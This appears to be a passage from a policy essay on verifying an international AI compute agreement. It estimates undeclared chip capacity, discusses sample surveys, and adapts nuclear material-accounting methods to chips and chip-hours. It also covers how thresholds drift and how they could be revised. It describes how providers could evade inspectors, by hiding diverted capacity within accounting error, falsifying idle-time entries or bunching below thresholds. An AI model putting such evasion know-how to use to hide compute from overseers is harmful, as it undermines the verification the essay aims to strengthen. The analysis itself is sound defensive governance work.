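The sizes of the declared providers suggest how many undeclared ones there are and how large they are. In the invented example, 25 providers have more than 50,000 H100e and 625 have more than 500, so lowering the size threshold a hundredfold multiplies the number of providers above it by 25. If the pattern continues, 15,625 providers have more than 5 H100e, and 15,000 of them are in the tail. If the tail providers are also a hundred times smaller on average than the mid-sized hosts, they average 40 H100e each, or 600,000 in total.

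Scher and colleagues make a similar assumption, known as a power law or Pareto distribution, to estimate how quickly governments could locate the world's chips. The assumption gives a useful first guess, but it is sensitive to missing data. If another 400 mid-sized hosts of average size had failed to declare, there would be 1,025 providers above 500 H100e, and the same calculation would put the tail at 1.64 million H100e instead of 0.6 million. The pattern might also not hold among small operators, since universities and hobbyists buy chips for different reasons than cloud companies do.

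Satellite images are little help in measuring the tail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may sit inside existing buildings with no distinctive features. At the ratio Epoch AI estimated for Abilene, 50 megawatts of computing equipment supports about 43,000 H100e, close to the invented upper threshold, so the images could help inspectors find a hidden member of the top tier. Electricity data is also little help with the tail, because a single H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, and a server with eight of them would be hard to pick out in an office block.

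### Surveying a sample

A survey would measure the known part of the tail better than any of these methods. Statisticians could draw operators at random from the sales records and ask how many chips they have, whether they rent them out and what general kind of work the chips do. Suppose the tail consists of 15,000 operators with an average of 40 H100e and a standard deviation of 80, because a few are much larger than the rest. A random sample of 1,000 would give the total to within about 75,000 H100e, with 95% confidence. A 5% uncertainty in production leaves an error more than ten times as large.

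The survey should be used for statistics, not enforcement. If an honest answer could lead to a fine, operators would understate their capacity or refuse to reply. American law bars the Census Bureau from giving individual answers to the police or tax authorities, and an AI agreement could likewise keep the answers from inspectors and publish only totals. Statisticians could visit a small part of the sample, with the operators' consent, to check the answers.

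Refusals could still bias the result. If 30% of operators didn't reply, and they averaged 60 H100e while the rest averaged 40, the survey would report 600,000 H100e when the true figure was 690,000. The survey would also miss operators who aren't in the sales records and violators, who would lie or decline to take part. But the survey would help governments interpret a list of missing serial numbers. If the records imply that 1 million H100e are outside the top two tiers and the survey accounts for 600,000, inspectors should look for the other 400,000.

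### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have a name for this kind of discrepancy. Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the difference between how much nuclear material should be at a site according to its books and how much is there when people measure it. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the equation

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

The MUF should be zero for material that comes in countable items, such as fuel assemblies, and inspectors investigate any other result. They expect some discrepancy at plants that process powders and liquids, because no measurement is exact. The expected uncertainty ranges from 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant to 1% at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and it can reach 25% in separate waste stores.

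AI monitoring would involve both kinds of accounting. Chips are items, so a register of serial numbers should balance exactly, and even one missing rack should be explained. Chip-hours are more like powders and liquids, with some measurement error, because clocks drift, jobs crash and log entries go missing. An agreement could allow a 1% error in chip-hours, but allowing the same error in the chip count would be needlessly lax.

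For bulk material, inspectors compare the MUF with its standard deviation, σ, which they calculate from the errors of the individual measurements. They typically treat a discrepancy as significant if it exceeds 2σ or 3σ. Measurement error alone would produce a discrepancy above 2σ about 4.6% of the time and above 3σ about 0.3%. The higher limit causes fewer false alarms but lets a violator take more material undetected.

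Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes a formula that the IAEA once used to work out the smallest loss it could expect to detect:

*E* = 3.29 × *δ* × *A*,

where *A* is the amount of material a plant handles between inventories and *δ* is the relative uncertainty. The factor of 3.29 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real loss. Each requires a margin of about 1.645 σ. For Japan's Rokkasho plant, with an uncertainty of 1% and one inventory a year, the result was 246 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA's goal was to detect the loss of 8 kilograms.

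An average AI provider in the top tier has 680,000 H100e. If the yearly uncertainty in its chip-hours is 1%, the same formula implies that it would have to divert about 22,400 H100e, enough for nearly 450,000 agents, before inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing. More frequent accounts would help if the errors are random. With 26 independent fortnightly accounts, each with an uncertainty of 1%, the yearly uncertainty falls to about 0.2% and the detectable loss to 4,400 H100e. But averaging doesn't remove a systematic error, such as a meter that always reads slightly low.

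A violator can also exploit the expected error. In what the IAEA calls diversion into MUF, someone removes so little material that it passes as measurement error. The operator may also adjust unchecked entries, such as waste or losses, until the books show the desired result. The equivalent entries at an AI provider would be idle time and breakdowns, so inspectors should verify those with particular care.

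### How nuclear inspectors handled discrepancies

In practice, deciding whether a discrepancy matters has been political as well as statistical. Lyman describes a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, where powder stuck to the equipment and the MUF had grown to about 69 kilograms by 1994. The operator's instruments measured this residue with an uncertainty of about 15%, so the IAEA couldn't rule out that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing. It wanted the operator to cut open the sealed equipment and recover the powder, but the operator refused until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. The clean-up took another two years and cost $100 million.

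A 2005 audit at Britain's Sellafield plant found 29.6 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for. The Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium* reported that the UK Atomic Energy Authority considered the amount within international standards and saw no evidence of a real loss. That may well have been true, but at the time a pipe elsewhere on the site had been leaking for months. By the time staff found the leak, solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium had collected inside the building. The accounting department was the first to notice a problem, about eight months after the leak began.

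An AI agreement should therefore specify how large a discrepancy must be to require an investigation, the deadline for the provider to resolve it, and what happens if it doesn't. Inspectors should also add up discrepancies across periods, because a provider whose unexplained hours stay just below the limit every fortnight may never trigger an investigation, even though its yearly total would stand out.

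### The total in the invented example

The residual is all the capacity whose use nobody has verified. It includes the tail, false declarations that inspectors don't detect and errors in the accounts of the largest providers. Suppose that 5% of mid-sized capacity is falsely declared, which is a plausible allowance. Even if inspections never missed a violation, a year of 60 visits that found none could not rule out, at 95% confidence, that about 28 of the 600 hosts (just under 5%) were violators.

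| Source | If large providers' accounts are 1% off | If they are 6% off |
|---|---|---|
| Errors at the largest providers (17 million H100e) | 170,000 | 1,020,000 |
| Undetected false declarations (5% of 2.4 million) | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| The tail | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Total | 890,000 | 1,740,000 |
| Share of 20 million | 4.5% | 8.7% |

Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to the higher figure under adversarial pressure. In that case, the most closely monitored companies account for 59% of the residual and the tail for 34%. With a 1% error, the tail's share rises to two-thirds.

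Both totals leave out chips that large cloud companies rent to small tenants, though the companies often can't tell what those tenants do with them. If such tenants used a tenth of the top tier's capacity and inspectors counted it as unverified, that would add 1.7 million H100e and nearly triple the lower total. A large hidden data centre would also add to the residual, unless the estimate of the tail already included its chips.

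The power law allows a rough comparison of possible improvements. If it also holds within the tail, about half of the tail's capacity belongs to operators with more than 100 H100e, and about 86% to those with more than 16. The figures below start from the higher total and assume that 5% of any newly declared capacity is also false.

| Improvement | Reduction in the residual | Companies affected |
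|---|---|---|
| Cut the error at the largest providers from 6% to 1% | 850,000 H100e | 25 |
| Lower the lower threshold from 500 to 16 | About 490,000 | About 6,300 new ones |
| Lower the lower threshold from 500 to 100 | About 290,000 | About 1,300 new ones |
| Halve undetected false declarations | 60,000 | 600 |

Better accounts at 25 companies would achieve more than monitoring the entire tail. They would also reduce the capacity that any one actor could misuse in secret, which for many purposes matters more than the total. A provider of Google's size, with 5 million H100e, could hide 300,000 within a 6% error. Even within a 1% error it could hide 50,000, as many as the smallest company in the top tier has. The accuracy required of a provider should therefore rise with its size.

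Once the error is down to 1%, the best next step is to lower the threshold to 100 H100e. Lowering it further to 16 would bring in another 5,000 operators and reduce the total by about another 200,000. More inspections of mid-sized hosts would reduce the total only slightly, but they would help deter a host from secretly turning over all its chips to one project.

### Why a fixed threshold drifts

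A threshold set in chips becomes looser with each generation of hardware. One GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so a limit of 500 chips would allow about two and a half times as much computing if operators replaced H100s with GB200s. Counting in H100e or operations per second fixes this, but what a given amount of computing can do would still change over time.

The lower threshold of 500 H100e corresponds to 10,000 agents at 20 agents per H100e. In general, to keep the number of agents at *A* when each H100e can run *a* of them, the threshold has to be

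*T* = *A* / *a*.

Over a recent year, the average H100e became about 1.8 times as productive at agentic work. If that continued, the threshold would have to fall from 500 to about 280 after one year, 150 after two and 85 after three.

Software improves faster than hardware. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the price of AI computation falls 30% a year, while the price per token falls about fortyfold. If prices reflect costs, about 28-fold of that comes from better software and smaller models. An operator who can run 10,000 agents of a given quality on 500 H100e today could then run 280,000 of the same quality a year later. Few people would cut the threshold to 18 H100e to offset this, since the rest of the world would have the same cheap agents and many of last year's dangers might have become manageable. But an agreement with such a threshold would at least have to state whether it limits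 the number of agents or the work they can do.

But cheaper chips would also bring more companies above a fixed threshold. With prices falling by 30% a year, the money that buys 500 H100e now would buy more than 700 next year. The threshold therefore becomes more burdensome for the companies above it and less protective against those below it.

### What should trigger a revision

| Change | Evidence | Sensible response |
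|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | More agents per H100e in standard tests | Lower the threshold in proportion |
| Cheaper inference | Less computing needed for the same task | Check whether the tolerated number of agents is still safe |
| Better open-weight models | Longer tasks, or success in tests of dangerous skills | Reduce the tolerated number of agents, or control the models |
| Growth of the tail | A survey total above an agreed limit | Lower the threshold or limit small sales |
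| Bunching below a threshold | Many providers just under the line | Tighten the aggregation rule before moving the threshold |

Governments could use Epoch AI's existing index of inference performance as evidence about chips. For evidence about models, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its technical body test models that developers train within its limits, to learn what a given amount of computation can now achieve. The body would also watch for better ways of using old models, since a new prompting method might greatly improve a model that people have already downloaded. This second task is particularly important for the tail, where providers could become more dangerous without buying more chips.

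An agreement should also allow for sudden jumps in training efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. After another such advance, a yearly review might come too late.

### Frequent revision or predictable rules

Companies have good reasons to want stable thresholds. They plan data centres years ahead, and a host that bought 400 H100e to stay in the bottom tier would resent having to declare them a few months later. Frequent changes also give governments more chances to bargain for an advantage, such as a threshold just above the size of the companies they favour.

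Under the draft treaty, the technical body could change definitions and methods unless the executive council vetoed the change, while amendments to the treaty itself would need the council's consensus. A conference would review the agreement every three years, though Scher and colleagues say reviews may need to be more frequent. At a rate of 1.8 times a year, a threshold left unchanged between conferences would become almost six times too generous.

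Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as protection against pressure to relax the limits. For an inference threshold, it could have the opposite effect, because a fixed threshold loosens by itself and a country that wanted looser limits would only have to block every revision.

A published formula would reduce this problem. For instance, the agreement could require the lower threshold to be recalculated every January from an index of agents per H100e, with the result announced six months before it took effect and no more than a halving allowed in one year. The change would happen automatically unless both countries voted to stop it, so neither government could block a tightening alone. Companies could also forecast their duties. The technical body would keep an emergency power for sudden advances, with an expiry date so that a temporary measure didn't become permanent by neglect.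 The remaining weakness is the index, which both countries would have reason to dispute.

### If small operators later need monitoring

Critics can fairly object that exempting the tail only postpones the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that distributed training may make it necessary to monitor even relatively small data centres. Scher and colleagues expect that if algorithms keep improving at the historical rate, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres will no longer be enough.

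Baker suggests starting with an incomplete verification system whose legal powers and precedents would let governments quickly close the gaps later. Nuclear inspections grew this way, from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities. This precedent might alarm privacy advocates, because it implies that a regime for data centres could grow to cover home computers.

Critics raised this objection to Plan A in 2026, calling its chip controls a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten replied that registering factories, buyers and data centres resembles the American rules for addictive medicines, which burden manufacturers and pharmacies without turning the country into a surveillance state. A single H100 costs about $40,000, so the rules wouldn't affect phones or laptops. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on such devices would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones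 and computers. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to roughly double, governments could cap it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they couldn't train AI.

This is a good defence of registering chip sales, but it is less complete for inference. A home computer can run a small model without being connected to anything, and a chip that can't train a model may still run one. If small models became dangerous, governments would have to restrict the models themselves or look into people's homes. Plan A would restrict the models by banning the training of new open-weight models after 2030, but would not search anyone's computer for old ones. That protects privacy but limits people who want to run and modify a model without a company's permission. Astral Codex Ten accepts that this is a real drawback, and raises the concern that a government might adopt the ban but drop the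 plan's measures for spreading power more widely.

Most of the invented tail doesn't raise this dilemma. At 2025 prices, 100 H100e cost about $3 million and 16 cost $500,000, so operators of that size are mostly businesses and institutions, which already file accounts and pay taxes on their equipment. They could declare how many chips they have without revealing anyone's conversations. The privacy objection is much stronger below 16 H100e, where the operator and the user are often the same person. An agreement could therefore let its technical body move the lower threshold anywhere between 16 and 500 H100e, but require an amendment approved by national legislatures to move it below 16.
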